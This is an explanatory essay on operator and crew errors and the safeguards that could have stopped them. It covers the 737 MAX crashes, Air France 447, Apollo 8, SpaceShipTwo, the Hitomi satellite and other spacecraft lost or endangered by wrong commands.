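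The KNKT considered the missing AOA DISAGREE alert important for maintenance too. After flight 043, an engineer in Jakarta worked from the reported airspeed and altitude warnings. The instructions for those faults, unlike the instructions for AOA DISAGREE, did not include a test of the angle-of-attack values. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the Lion Air crews did not know it existed.

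### How much the crews and engineers contributed

The investigators found serious failures at Lion Air as well. A presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, traces the faulty sensor to an overhaul by Xtra Aerospace in November 2017. The engineer in Denpasar said the sensor had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, the sensor failed, as it should have. Xtra said an FAA enforcement action did not indicate that the company was responsible for the accident.

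The captain of flight 043 did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches in his maintenance report, and he returned the switches to normal. If he had reported them, the engineers and the next crew would have understood the problem much better. His flight met the definition of a serious incident, which required an official investigation, but the airline's duty manager judged from the incomplete report that the fault was ordinary.

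The first officer on the fatal flight had shown weaknesses in aircraft handling during training, and the captain's records included criticism of his teamwork. The accident archive BAAA reproduces the KNKT's finding that problems from training reappeared on the flight. Both pilots were still experienced, with more than 5,000 flying hours each. An aircraft maker has to expect some airline crews to be less able than its test pilots, and even able crews to coordinate badly at times.

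*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report by calling Boeing the catalyst for a disaster that would not have occurred without the other factors. That is a fair description of the first crash. Both crashes involved reliance on one sensor and on a rapid human correction, whereas the misaligned replacement sensor and the incomplete maintenance report were present only in the Lion Air crash.

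Investigators disagreed more sharply about the second crash. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking company, reports that the Ethiopian authorities gave MCAS as the only probable cause, and that the American and French agencies, unusually, published separate comments. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but criticises the Ethiopian report for not exploring pilot performance. Some participants in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role. The NTSB's recommendations do not settle the dispute, because its chairman said at their release that they did not analyse the pilots' actions.

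If pilots struggled to control the aircraft's speed or share tasks while the stick shaker was active, a manufacturer needs to know that before it relies on pilots to correct the automation. Studying the pilots' actions for this purpose would not excuse the design.

### How the redesign changed the pilots' task

In its 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing announced three changes to MCAS. It would activate only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false angle of attack, and pilots could always overcome its movement with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for about 20 months.

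Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors does the most to reduce the need for a correct human response. The readings differed by about 20° or more on all three flights, so the redesigned MCAS would have stayed off and the crews would have had no nose-down movement to diagnose. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is enough for MCAS to switch itself off. The comparison would not help if both sensors failed in the same way.

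The limits on repetition and strength protect against pilots misunderstanding the movement. If it is single and limited, they can still hold the nose up by pulling on the column, as they would naturally do. They no longer have to find the cut-out switches before further movements make the column too heavy.

The working AOA DISAGREE message, revised manuals and simulator training are a different kind of protection, since they help only if the pilots notice, remember and act. Boeing claimed that the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash "from ever happening again". The redesigned logic supports that claim for nose-down movements caused by a single faulty sensor, but one faulty sensor can still set off a stick shaker and make the airspeed readings disagree.

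### Air France 447 and the stall warning that stopped

The NTSB compared the MAX crews' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, while the captain was out of the cockpit.

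Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover. The co-pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, then stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack. The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. AVweb's *Air France 447* explains that the aircraft's systems had classed the airspeed values as invalid and automatically shut the warning off. According to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the measured speed had dropped so low because the aircraft was falling nose-up at an angle of attack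 above 40°.

When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. Because this correct action had restarted a warning that an earlier wrong action had silenced, a pilot who believed the warning could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused a stall.

Nobody can tell from the recordings whether this pilot reasoned that way. The BEA found that the valid angle-of-attack readings never fell below 35°, so his brief nose-down inputs were far too small to end the stall. But the warning was misleading whether or not it affected him, and Flying magazine reports that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. Designers had sensible reasons to discard unreliable data, but they also needed to tell the pilots that the warning was unavailable, because silence normally means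 there is no stall.

### Rules on crew error and alerts

Two US certification rules address these problems. The first, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to give the crew what they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide how to respond. Alerts must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. The Lion Air crews could detect their warnings, but the warnings did not indicate that a sensor was wrong or that the stabiliser was the most urgent problem. The FAA did not hold the MAX to every part of the rule, because the aircraft was derived from a much older 737 and Boeing had argued that full compliance was impractical.

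The other rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013 and covers equipment that the crew uses in flight. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the kinds of error that designers can reasonably expect. The rule excludes skill errors in manual flying, and a manufacturer might classify the first officer's insufficient trimming on flight 610 as one. An investigator could answer that he trimmed too little because nobody had told him about MCAS.

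In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations that went beyond the MAX. It asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a malfunction. It also wanted cockpit systems to show pilots which action is most urgent. After the Air France 447 crash, the BEA had similarly asked for a dedicated warning to help crews understand what had failed.

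Congress acted on some of these concerns in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant changes to existing designs use realistic pilot response times. It also barred approval of new airliners after 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise. In December 2022 Congress exempted designs already awaiting approval, including two more versions of the MAX.

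In exchange, Congress required two improvements across the MAX fleet. Existing aircraft must have them within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10. One is an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, which can help identify a faulty sensor. The other lets pilots silence a false stick shaker, like the one that shook the captain's control column on Lion Air 043 all the way to Jakarta.

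## Wrong crew actions on Apollo 8 and SpaceShipTwo

The equipment was working on Apollo 8 and SpaceShipTwo, whereas the 737 MAX crews were reacting to a faulty sensor. In both cases, the trouble began when a highly trained crew member did something that would have been right at another point in the flight. The Apollo 8 crew needed a little over an hour to correct the mistake, while the one on SpaceShipTwo destroyed the vehicle and killed the co-pilot who had made it.

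### How Lovell selected a prelaunch program

On Christmas Day 1968, Apollo 8 was returning from the first crewed flight around the Moon. Jim Lovell was navigating by measuring angles between stars and the Moon's horizon, and he typed commands to the guidance computer on a keypad. "Verb 37" meant that the next number was a program to run. According to *Day 5*, an annotated transcript of this part of the flight (Woods, O'Brien and Smeaton, 2001), he needed to enter Verb 37 and 23 for the star-sighting program, then a different verb and 01 for the star Alpheratz. Instead, he typed 01 straight after Verb 37, and the computer started Program 01, which prepares the guidance system for launch.

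This was a slip, since Lovell knew which program he wanted. The keypad made the slip easy because 01 was a valid number for both a star and a program. He was also short of sleep.

The computer lost track of which way the spacecraft was pointing. It normally worked this out from a platform that gyroscopes held steady and a stored matrix relating the platform to the stars, and Program 01 upset both. The program also overwrote the W-matrix, a table the computer used to weight each new star sighting. Program 01 and the W-matrix shared some memory cells to save space, which was safe only if nobody ran Program 01 in flight. The spacecraft's stored position and velocity survived. When Lovell asked about them, Mike Collins, the astronaut relaying messages from Houston, told him that the controllers had checked the values and they were good.

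Houston could see the computer's state through telemetry, and within three minutes of Lovell's first report Collins asked whether he had entered Verb 37 and 01. The crew then rebuilt the alignment. Lovell sighted the stars Rigel and Sirius to give the computer a rough orientation. Houston radioed up a new reference matrix, and Lovell used it to align the platform precisely. All this took about 33 minutes. About 40 minutes later, Houston gave him the keystrokes to reset the W-matrix. Controllers also arranged to copy the computer's whole erasable memory to the ground and check it bit by bit, after Frank Borman, the commander, asked whether anything needed for re-entry might be damaged.

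Woods and colleagues also relate a more alarming version from Robert Kurson's 2018 book. In it, the spacecraft began to turn, and Bill Anders, the third crew member, tried to stop it by following an attitude display that was also tumbling. The radio transcript shows none of this, though the crew may not have transmitted it. In either version the crew had time to recover, because the next planned course correction was more than 15 hours away and re-entry was about 40 hours away. The same mistake just before an engine burn could have been far more dangerous.

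### Hamilton's account of the guard she proposed

Margaret Hamilton, who came to lead the programming of Apollo's onboard flight software, had worried about this mistake. At a 2001 conference of Apollo engineers, she recalled asking for permission to add more error detection so that the software would reject an astronaut's mistaken command (Hamilton, 2001, *Margaret Hamilton's introduction*). She said the request was refused because the extra code would mean more software to debug and because astronauts "were trained never to make mistakes". Her team instead added a program note to the documentation against selecting Program 01 in flight.

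In Hack the Moon's *Margaret Hamilton Inside Command Module*, Hamilton traces the idea for the guard to her young daughter Lauren, who crashed a simulation by selecting Program 01 mid-flight. Accounts differ on who rejected the guard. Hamilton says there that she does not know which people at NASA or MIT rejected it, while a *Wired* article quoted by Tsai (2015) in *That Would Never Happen* attributes the decision to NASA.

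The flight transcript confirms that Lovell selected Program 01, and half an hour later he told Houston, "It was my goof". Hack the Moon's *Margaret Hamilton* overstates the damage when it describes the mistake as destroying the navigation data, which the team then helped to upload again. The position and velocity were intact, and Houston had to upload only the reference matrix. The transcript doesn't show whether anyone had refused a guard. The evidence for that is Hamilton's own memory more than thirty years later, though she has told the story consistently. According to the same Hack the Moon page, she got approval only after Apollo 8.

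The worry about debugging was reasonable, since a faulty guard could have blocked a program the crew needed. The argument from training was much weaker, because practice makes slips rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and an astronaut who types thousands of commands on a long flight has many chances to make one.

### The early unlocking on SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic's tourist flights. A carrier aircraft released it at about 46,000 feet, and it fired its motor and climbed steeply. Its tail assembly, called the "feather", pivoted upwards by 60° to slow and stabilise the plane on the way back. Two locks held the feather down. The co-pilot had one handle for the locks and another for the actuators that raised and lowered the feather.

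The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) reconstructs SpaceShipTwo's fourth powered flight, on 31 October 2014, from telemetry and a cockpit camera. The co-pilot was to call out Mach 0.8 (0.8 times the speed of sound), read out the stabiliser angle and unlock the feather at Mach 1.4. He called out Mach 0.8 on time, but a second and a half later, at a displayed speed of Mach 0.82, he said "unlocking" and began to move the lock handle.

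| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Rocket motor starts |
| 7.8 | Co-pilot calls Mach 0.8 |
| 9.3 | Co-pilot says "unlocking" |
| 10.4 | Both locks open |
| 11.5 | Feather starts to move |
| 13.0 | Vehicle begins to break up |
| 23–26 | Likely time of reaching Mach 1.4, from simulator tests |

Neither pilot touched the handle that raised the feather. Between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.0, air flowing over the tail pushed it upwards with more force than the actuators could resist. Scaled had designed the actuators that way because it expected the locks to hold the tail in place at those speeds. Above Mach 1 the air pushed the tail down instead, so unlocking at Mach 1.4 was safe. At Mach 0.82, opening the locks let the air raise the feather, and the vehicle folded in half around the hinge. The breakup threw the pilot clear, and he survived, badly injured, because his parachute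 opened automatically.

Unlocking the feather during the climb was a safety measure. If the locks jammed, the crew needed to know before Mach 1.8, while they could still shut down the motor and glide home. Beyond that speed, they would climb so high that returning without the feather would be much more dangerous. A caution message therefore appeared if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, which the craft reached less than three seconds after Mach 1.4. But as Smithsonian Magazine notes, there was no warning against unlocking too early. Four days before the accident, the co-pilot had unlocked late in the simulator, triggered the message and discussed it afterwards. He may have become more concerned about unlocking late than early, although nobody can know what he was thinking.

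The NTSB thought it unlikely that the co-pilot had misread another number on the display. It concluded that he had probably recalled his tasks in the wrong order, working from memory under time pressure and with vibration and acceleration he had not felt for 18 months. He had done 112 simulator runs in the preceding weeks, but the simulator did not move. The Space Review adds that this was the first test flight on which anyone had to unlock the feather while the motor was firing.

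### What the hazard analysis left out

Scaled knew that the feather must not rise during the climb, and a 2011 presentation had called this catastrophic. But the presentation assumed that the pilots had unlocked the feather at the right time, so that only an actuator fault could raise it. The company's hazard analysis also assumed that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time. Scaled's general manager told the NTSB that the company had not considered that a pilot might unlock the feather before Mach 1.4.

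The pilots knew the rule but perhaps not how dangerous breaking it would be. Investigators found only two documents involving the pilots that mentioned the heavy tail loads, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011, and neither said that early unlocking would be catastrophic. There had also been a sign of the danger on an earlier flight, when the loads briefly overcame the actuators during a test near the design limits and moved the unlocked feather about 0.8° before the actuators regained control.

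The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error with catastrophic results. It put the co-pilot's action second, as an error that this failure had made possible. That order is justified because the company had years to find a problem that the co-pilot had only seconds to avoid.

### Guards, arming switches and interlocks

Designers have several ways to protect a dangerous control. A guarded switch has a cover or notch that the operator must get past, which prevents an accidental knock from moving it. Arm-and-execute controls require two separate actions, and the first only enables the second. SpaceShipTwo's rocket motor had an "arm" switch and a "fire" switch. To release SpaceShipTwo from its carrier aircraft, its pilots armed the mechanism and the carrier's co-pilot triggered the drop. A software interlock can reject a command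 given in the wrong phase of flight. Undo lets the operator reverse an action.

The table compares how these measures did work, or probably would have worked, in the two cases.

| Safeguard | Lovell selects Program 01 | Co-pilot unlocks early |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on the control | Little use on a keypad he used constantly | Present, but he moved the handle around the notch on purpose |
| Confirmation by the same person | Would probably have caught it | Would probably have missed it |
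| Separate arm and execute actions | Would probably have caught it | Present, but the first action was enough to cause the breakup |
| Flight-phase interlock | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Undo | Possible, but took over an hour | Practically impossible in about a second |

The two handles for SpaceShipTwo's feather looked like an arm-and-execute design. Such a design works only if nothing happens after the first action until someone takes the second. That was true of the feather above Mach 1, but just below Mach 1 the air could deploy it after the first handle was used, even if nobody touched the second.

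A confirmation prompt catches slips better than intended errors, so it would probably have helped Lovell but not the SpaceShipTwo co-pilot. Lovell reported that Program 01 had come up "for some reason", so he recognised the number as wrong as soon as he saw it. If the computer had displayed "Program 01?" and waited for another keystroke, he would very likely have cancelled it. The co-pilot announced that he was unlocking the feather as he did it, so he would probably have agreed to a prompt reading "Unlock feather?" A prompt that also showed the required speed might have helped, but his display already showed the current speed.

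If half of all wrong commands were slips and half came from wrong beliefs, a confirmation prompt that caught 90% of the slips and none of the others would prevent only 45% of the errors. A second prompt to the same person would barely help.

Confirmation by a second person is better if that person has time to think. Scaled's engineers and test pilots said that the pilot flying did not cross-check the speed for unlocking because he was too busy during the climb. He did not know that the co-pilot had unlocked early. Even if he had heard the word "unlocking" and understood it at once, he would have had only 1.1 seconds before the locks opened.

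A flight-phase interlock can work without either pilot noticing anything, but it needs reliable data. When SpaceShipTwo's display switched from air measurements to inertial ones just before the Mach 0.8 call, its speed reading fell from Mach 0.795 to Mach 0.705. The inertial system measured speed relative to the ground, and the vehicle was flying into a headwind. An interlock would have to allow for such disagreements. That was feasible here because the dangerous speeds ended at about Mach 1, well below the planned unlocking at Mach 1.4.

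### NASA's requirements on crew error and manual control

NASA calls a spacecraft human-rated when it judges it safe enough to carry people. Its human-rating standard of December 2023 has two requirements on crew error. The first, 4.3.3 (quoted in NASA's *HR-33*), requires designers to make the system "tolerate inadvertent operator action (minimum of one inadvertent action)" without a catastrophic event, and to confirm this with a human error analysis. The second, 4.3.4 (quoted in NASA's *HR-34*), requires the system to tolerate such an action even "in the presence of any single system failure". An operator is anyone who commands or interfaces with the system during the mission, including staff in control centres. Wrong commands from control centres can also destroy a spacecraft, as happened to the Japanese satellite Hitomi.

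A system's failure tolerance is the number of failures it can withstand without a catastrophe, so it is zero if a single failure can cause one. NASA generally requires a tolerance of at least one for system failures, and designers may not count emergency equipment towards it. For some hazards, such as the failure of a pressure vessel or the main structure, NASA instead accepts a design with enough spare strength, since carrying a second hull would make little sense.

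SpaceShipTwo did not have to meet NASA's standard, but it shows how to count error tolerance. One early unlocking destroyed the vehicle, so its tolerance for that error was zero. An interlock on the lock handle would raise the tolerance to one and satisfy 4.3.3. Alone, it would not satisfy 4.3.4, because an early unlocking would still cause a breakup if the interlock were broken. The designer would need a second barrier, such as actuators strong enough to hold the feather down without the locks, and the parachute that saved the pilot would not count as one.

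A manufacturer could take "inadvertent" to cover only a knocked switch or a mistyped number, which would exclude the co-pilot's error because he moved the handle deliberately. Guards are least able to stop errors of this kind. The required human error analysis makes this narrow reading harder to defend, because an analysis limited to accidental knocks would leave out much of human error.

NASA's human-rating requirements also state that the crew must be able to override higher-level software by hand, provided that switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer by hand, except during the climb through the atmosphere when structural and heating limits leave too little margin. The underlying aim, according to NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023), is that the crew can, as far as possible,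 recover the system after a failure.

### Rules for commercial spaceflight

The FAA's rules for commercial flights give much more weight to people on the ground. SAFTENG's *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Human Space Flight* summarises section 460.15, which requires operators to take precautions for human factors that could affect a crew's safety-critical work, including the layout of controls and the effects of acceleration and vibration. "Safety-critical" here means preventing the vehicle from harming the public, so the rule does not necessarily cover SpaceShipTwo's lock handle. It also has no equivalent of NASA's requirement that a system tolerate at least one error.

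The NTSB found that SpaceShipTwo's calculated impact point had stayed inside the approved area, as the rules required. Nobody on the ground was hurt, but one of the two people on board died.

The test programme was subject to a stricter rule, which required a company seeking an experimental permit to identify hazards that could result from human error. In 2013 the FAA found that Scaled's analysis did not meet this requirement and waived it without being asked. It issued two more waivers in 2014. The agency reasoned that Scaled's other precautions would prevent such hazards, but it did not establish whether they would protect against a single catastrophic mistake. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) reports that FAA managers had also blocked technical questions that did not directly concern public safety, some of which might have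 exposed the problem. Scaled also began consulting the agency only after it had designed and built the vehicle, when changes would have been expensive.

Industry has since written its own standard for the safety of the people on board. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Failure Tolerance for Occupant Safety of Suborbital Vehicles* defines a catastrophic event as loss of life or permanent disability, and it counts a function that operates at the wrong time as a type of failure. Such a standard binds a company only if the company adopts it or a regulator requires it.

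### Whether to block the crew

The case for blocking wrong actions is strongest when an error takes effect faster than anyone can correct it. Neither the co-pilot's training nor the colleague beside him could help in the second after the locks opened. collectSPACE (2015) reported that Virgin Galactic had designed an automatic mechanism for its next vehicle to prevent pilots from unlocking the feather at the wrong time, and had changed its training to make the consequences of doing so clear.

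The argument against blocking crew actions is that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a block can itself fail. Scaled had scheduled the unlocking during the climb because it feared the feather would not open, and an interlock stuck in the locked position would create the same danger. On the 737 MAX, software acted on a false sensor reading and crews struggled to overrule it. Hamilton, who had wanted the guard on Apollo, acknowledged the problem at a later meeting of the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project. She favoured a middle course in which designers do not "overdo it" but make the crucial areas safe.

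One compromise, proposed in *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026), is to use buttons and switches that stiffen when an action looks unsafe but still move if the operator pushes harder. The researchers have early prototypes but no evidence yet that the idea prevents errors. It might not have helped on SpaceShipTwo, where the handle already took some force to move and the co-pilot was leaning into it under acceleration.

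A designer can instead ask, for each phase of flight, whether any emergency could justify the action. At Mach 0.82, no emergency could justify opening SpaceShipTwo's feather locks, because doing so would tear the vehicle apart, so a firm block there would not take away an option the crew might need. During descent, a feather that stays locked may kill the crew, so they need a way to override a failed interlock. The override should take a different movement from ordinary unlocking, so that a pilot working from memory does not use it out of habit.

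## The loss of the Hitomi satellite after a wrong parameter was sent

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It broke apart in orbit on 26 March, before regular observations had begun. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. The crew errors on Apollo 8 and SpaceShipTwo took effect within seconds, but the operator error that destroyed Hitomi had no visible effect for four weeks. Someone on the ground had prepared wrong thruster settings, which the satellite did not use until it went into an emergency mode.

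### How a false rotation became a real one

JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to how the satellite calculated its attitude, the direction it was pointing. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, but with a small, steady error called a bias. The software estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscope readings with data from a star tracker, a camera used to determine attitude from the positions of stars, and then corrected the readings for it. If the estimate is wrong, a satellite that is holding still appears to be rotating.

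Shortly after 3:00 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi began a planned turn towards a distant galaxy. A timed command reset the attitude calculation after each turn, which made the bias estimate jump until data from the star tracker brought it back down. This time the tracker locked onto stars at about 4:10 but apparently lost them almost at once, leaving the estimate stuck at 21.7° per hour. By 4:14 the tracker was working again, but four minutes at that rate had put the calculated attitude off by about 1.4°. The software ignored tracker readings that differed from the calculated attitude by more than 1°, so it kept using the false estimate even though the tracker's readings were correct.

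To stop the apparent rotation, the software changed the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy wheels inside a satellite that turn it one way by spinning the other way. Because Hitomi had been holding still, the correction made it turn at about 22° per hour. A full turn would take more than 16 hours, but the solar panels were already turning away from the Sun.

Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they stop their normal work, point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. Hitomi should have entered safe mode when its panels turned too far from the Sun, but the software calculated the Sun's direction from the same false attitude and detected nothing wrong. The magnetic coils that normally slowed the wheels also needed a correct attitude, so the wheels kept gaining momentum. When their momentum passed its limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. With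 the wrong settings, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and an extended boom broke off.

| Japanese time, 26 March 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Last contact through the main Japanese station, with all readings normal |
| About 04:10 | False rotation appears and the wheels respond |
| 05:49–06:02 | Contact through Spain, with abnormal attitude, power and temperatures |
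| 07:31–07:44 | Second contact through Spain, with attitude and temperatures still abnormal |
| 09:52–10:04 | Contact through Australia, with the wheels at 93% of their momentum limit |
| 10:06–10:10 | Estimated switch to thrusters |
| About 10:37 | Estimated break-up |
| 16:40 | No signal at the next planned contact |

JAXA had no telemetry after 10:04, so the end of this sequence is a reconstruction, though a well-supported one. When investigators ran the flight software with the same star-tracker behaviour, the bias estimate stuck as it had in orbit. Their simulation of the wheels closely matched the last telemetry. With the wrong thruster settings, the simulated satellite reached about 150° per second, the speed at which the panels would break off. It is less certain why the tracker lost its stars. JAXA attributes the loss to a shortage of bright stars in view, because four earlier dropouts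 happened in similar conditions.

### Six minus signs

Some of Hitomi's instruments sat at the end of a boom. Extending the boom on 28 February changed how the satellite's mass was distributed, so operators had to update several stored values. On 25 February, JAXA and a company that helped operate the satellite had decided to update the thruster settings too, using the thrusters' measured performance. The teams had held about 20 coordination meetings to prepare the operations plan before launch, but the plan did not mention this task.

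The settings were a table of how long the software should fire each of four thrusters to turn the satellite in either direction around each of its three axes. An operator at the company copied the numbers from one program into another. The first program put a minus sign before the numbers for negative directions, but the second needed every number to be positive. The operator had used both programs before but was doing this task for the first time and did not know about the signs. The company had no manual for the programs because engineers had written them for their own use during development. The operator entered six of the twelve non-zero numbers with the wrong sign.

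JAXA illustrates the effect with round numbers. Suppose the satellite is spinning in the positive direction and needs 100 units of turning effort in the negative direction. With a correct table, thrusters 2 and 4 fire, and the firing times for the four thrusters are (0, 100, 0, 100). With the wrong signs, the times are (0, −100, 0, −100). To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them. Subtracting −100 gives (100, 0, 100, 0), so thrusters 1 and 3 fire instead, producing *positive* turning effort. This would speed up the spin the thrusters were supposed to stop, and the software would respond by commanding more of the same.

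The company had a simulator that could have exposed the error. One staff member asked another to run it but did not make clear that the thruster settings had changed and needed checking. Nobody checked for a result. JAXA did not confirm that the settings were ready before ordering the upload, and neither organisation required a simulation before an upload. On 28 February, an operator sent the settings as instructed.

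This was an intended error rather than a slip, so a confirmation prompt would probably not have caught it.

### Three contacts that nobody watched

The wrong attitude was visible in telemetry more than four hours before the thrusters took over. By the first contact through the station in Spain, the satellite had turned roughly 36° over about 100 minutes. But since 17 March, JAXA had used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring its condition.

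JAXA stopped monitoring every contact because astronomers wanted several turns a day and the main station could reach the satellite only five times a day, so some turns would have to finish out of contact. The team had worked up to this in stages, first completing turns within a contact and later letting timed commands run between contacts. JAXA (2016) stated in the final Japanese version of its report that the turn on 26 March was the first to start in the day's last contact with the main station and then go unmonitored at the next contacts.

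The team had not set any conditions for taking that step, and the star tracker was still not fully adjusted. It had dropped out or given invalid data 19 times since launch. JAXA later called the decision premature.

Even if operators had been watching, they might not have saved the satellite. They would have had to work out what was wrong, and if they had responded by ordering the thruster safe mode, they would have activated the wrong settings themselves.

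### How the design and management let the error through

Hitomi would have survived that day if the thruster parameters had had the correct signs, because the thrusters would have turned its solar panels back to the Sun. An independent check on the Sun's direction would also have saved it. JAXA's analysis indicates that a sun sensor with a wide enough view could have triggered a safe mode that used the reaction wheels. Entering that mode would also have switched the satellite to its backup attitude computer and cleared the false bias estimate, so the thrusters would never have fired.

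Hitomi had a sun sensor, but it was accurate only within 20°, while the satellite could normally point up to 30° from the Sun, so using the sensor might have triggered safe mode needlessly and interrupted observations. The designers considered and rejected two other automatic checks, including one that would react when the star tracker's data went unused. They relied instead on operators to notice a count of unused updates in the telemetry during contacts with the satellite. But the operations team had stopped monitoring those contacts, and nobody had given the operators adequate instructions for responding to the count.

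The project's management influenced these choices. JAXA's requirements for its contractors covered observing conditions in much more detail than safety. The project's managers were also responsible for its scientific results, and the division of duties between JAXA and its contractors was unclear. Training covered launch, the first day of critical operations and routine work, but not parameter changes.

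The operator's mistake was still the most dangerous single fault. Fixing the attitude software would have prevented the accident on 26 March, but the wrong thruster settings would have stayed on board and taken effect in the next emergency. But blaming the operator explains little about how the settings got there, because the organisation had given an untrained person a task with a hidden rule and no working check.

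### Phobos 1, Mars Global Surveyor and Voyager 2

Three other spacecraft received wrong commands from the ground, and two of them never recovered. Phobos 1 was a Soviet probe launched in July 1988 to study Mars and its moon Phobos. In late August, a controller sent it a command sequence with a single-character error. According to the usual account, the computer that checked commands was out of order and the controller did not wait for it to be repaired. The error activated a leftover ground-test routine that switched off the thrusters controlling the probe's attitude. The probe's solar panels turned away from the Sun, its batteries ran down, and it did not respond at the next contact on 2 September. These details come mostly from short retellings, so they are less certain than the account of Hitomi.

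NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) describes an error made while updating the spacecraft's memory. Two redundant control systems held slightly different values for the direction of the main antenna. The difference was too small to matter, but in June 2006 engineers sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. This removed the limits on the movement of the solar panels and corrupted the antenna direction that the spacecraft would use in an emergency.

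Neither change caused trouble until 2 November, when a command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software treated the panel as stuck and put the spacecraft into emergency mode, which left one battery facing the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly classified the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the full load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers could not see any of this because the second corrupted value had pointed the antenna away from Earth.

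NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake. Staffing had also shrunk as NASA extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, though it judged that such cuts can increase risk.

The Voyager 2 spacecraft survived a wrong command. On 21 July 2023, planned commands accidentally pointed its antenna 2° away from Earth. *NASA listens for Voyager 2 spacecraft after wrong command cuts contact* (Dunn, 2023) gives the shift as 2%, but NASA's figure is in degrees. Controllers could no longer exchange data with the spacecraft, but they picked up a faint carrier signal showing that it was still working.

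They used a large dish in Australia to send a much stronger command to turn Voyager 2's antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and NASA (2023) reported full communication again on 4 August, two weeks after the error. If the command had failed, the spacecraft would have reset its orientation automatically in October. There were only hours to save Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor, whereas Voyager 2 had power, a stable course and a scheduled reset that the wrong command had not affected.

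### Which safeguards would have stopped each error

The table gives the likely effect of six common safeguards on each error. The judgements about Phobos 1 and Voyager 2 are the least certain.

| Safeguard | Hitomi | Phobos 1 | Mars Global Surveyor | Voyager 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate every upload | Yes, if it tests the thruster safe mode | Probably | Only if it tests the panel limits or emergency mode | Probably |
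| Range and consistency checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they cover addresses | Yes, if they include Earth's direction |
| Hazardous-command flag | Only by prompting another check | Probably | Only by prompting another check | Only by prompting another check |
| Second-person review | Only with knowledge of the sign rule | Possibly | Yes, if the reviewer looks up the addresses | Possibly |
| Read back stored values | No | Only before execution | Yes | Only before execution |
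| Safe mode using unchanged data | Yes | Possibly | Partly | No, but an automatic reset limited the harm |

A simulation tests only the situations that engineers include in it. The wrong settings on Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor did no harm in normal operation, so both uploads could have passed a simulation limited to normal operation. Engineers also have to simulate the emergency modes that the changed values affect.

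Range checks reject impossible values, and consistency checks look for values that conflict with each other. A rule that no number in Hitomi's thruster table could be negative would have been enough to catch the error, and a programmer could have added it in minutes. On Mars Global Surveyor, the numbers may have looked reasonable, so software would have had to check that each one was going to the right address. An antenna direction that is 2° off is still a valid direction, so a check would catch the error only by comparing the direction with where Earth will be.

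A hazardous-command flag marks commands that could endanger the spacecraft and requires an extra step before anyone can send them. On Phobos 1, such a step might have blocked the shutdown of attitude control. For the other errors, a flag would have helped only if it prompted a better check. The flag also has to cover commands that look harmless. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) describes the upload that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor as a routine memory command, and JAXA found that Hitomi's teams had no shared understanding that setting the thruster values was critical.

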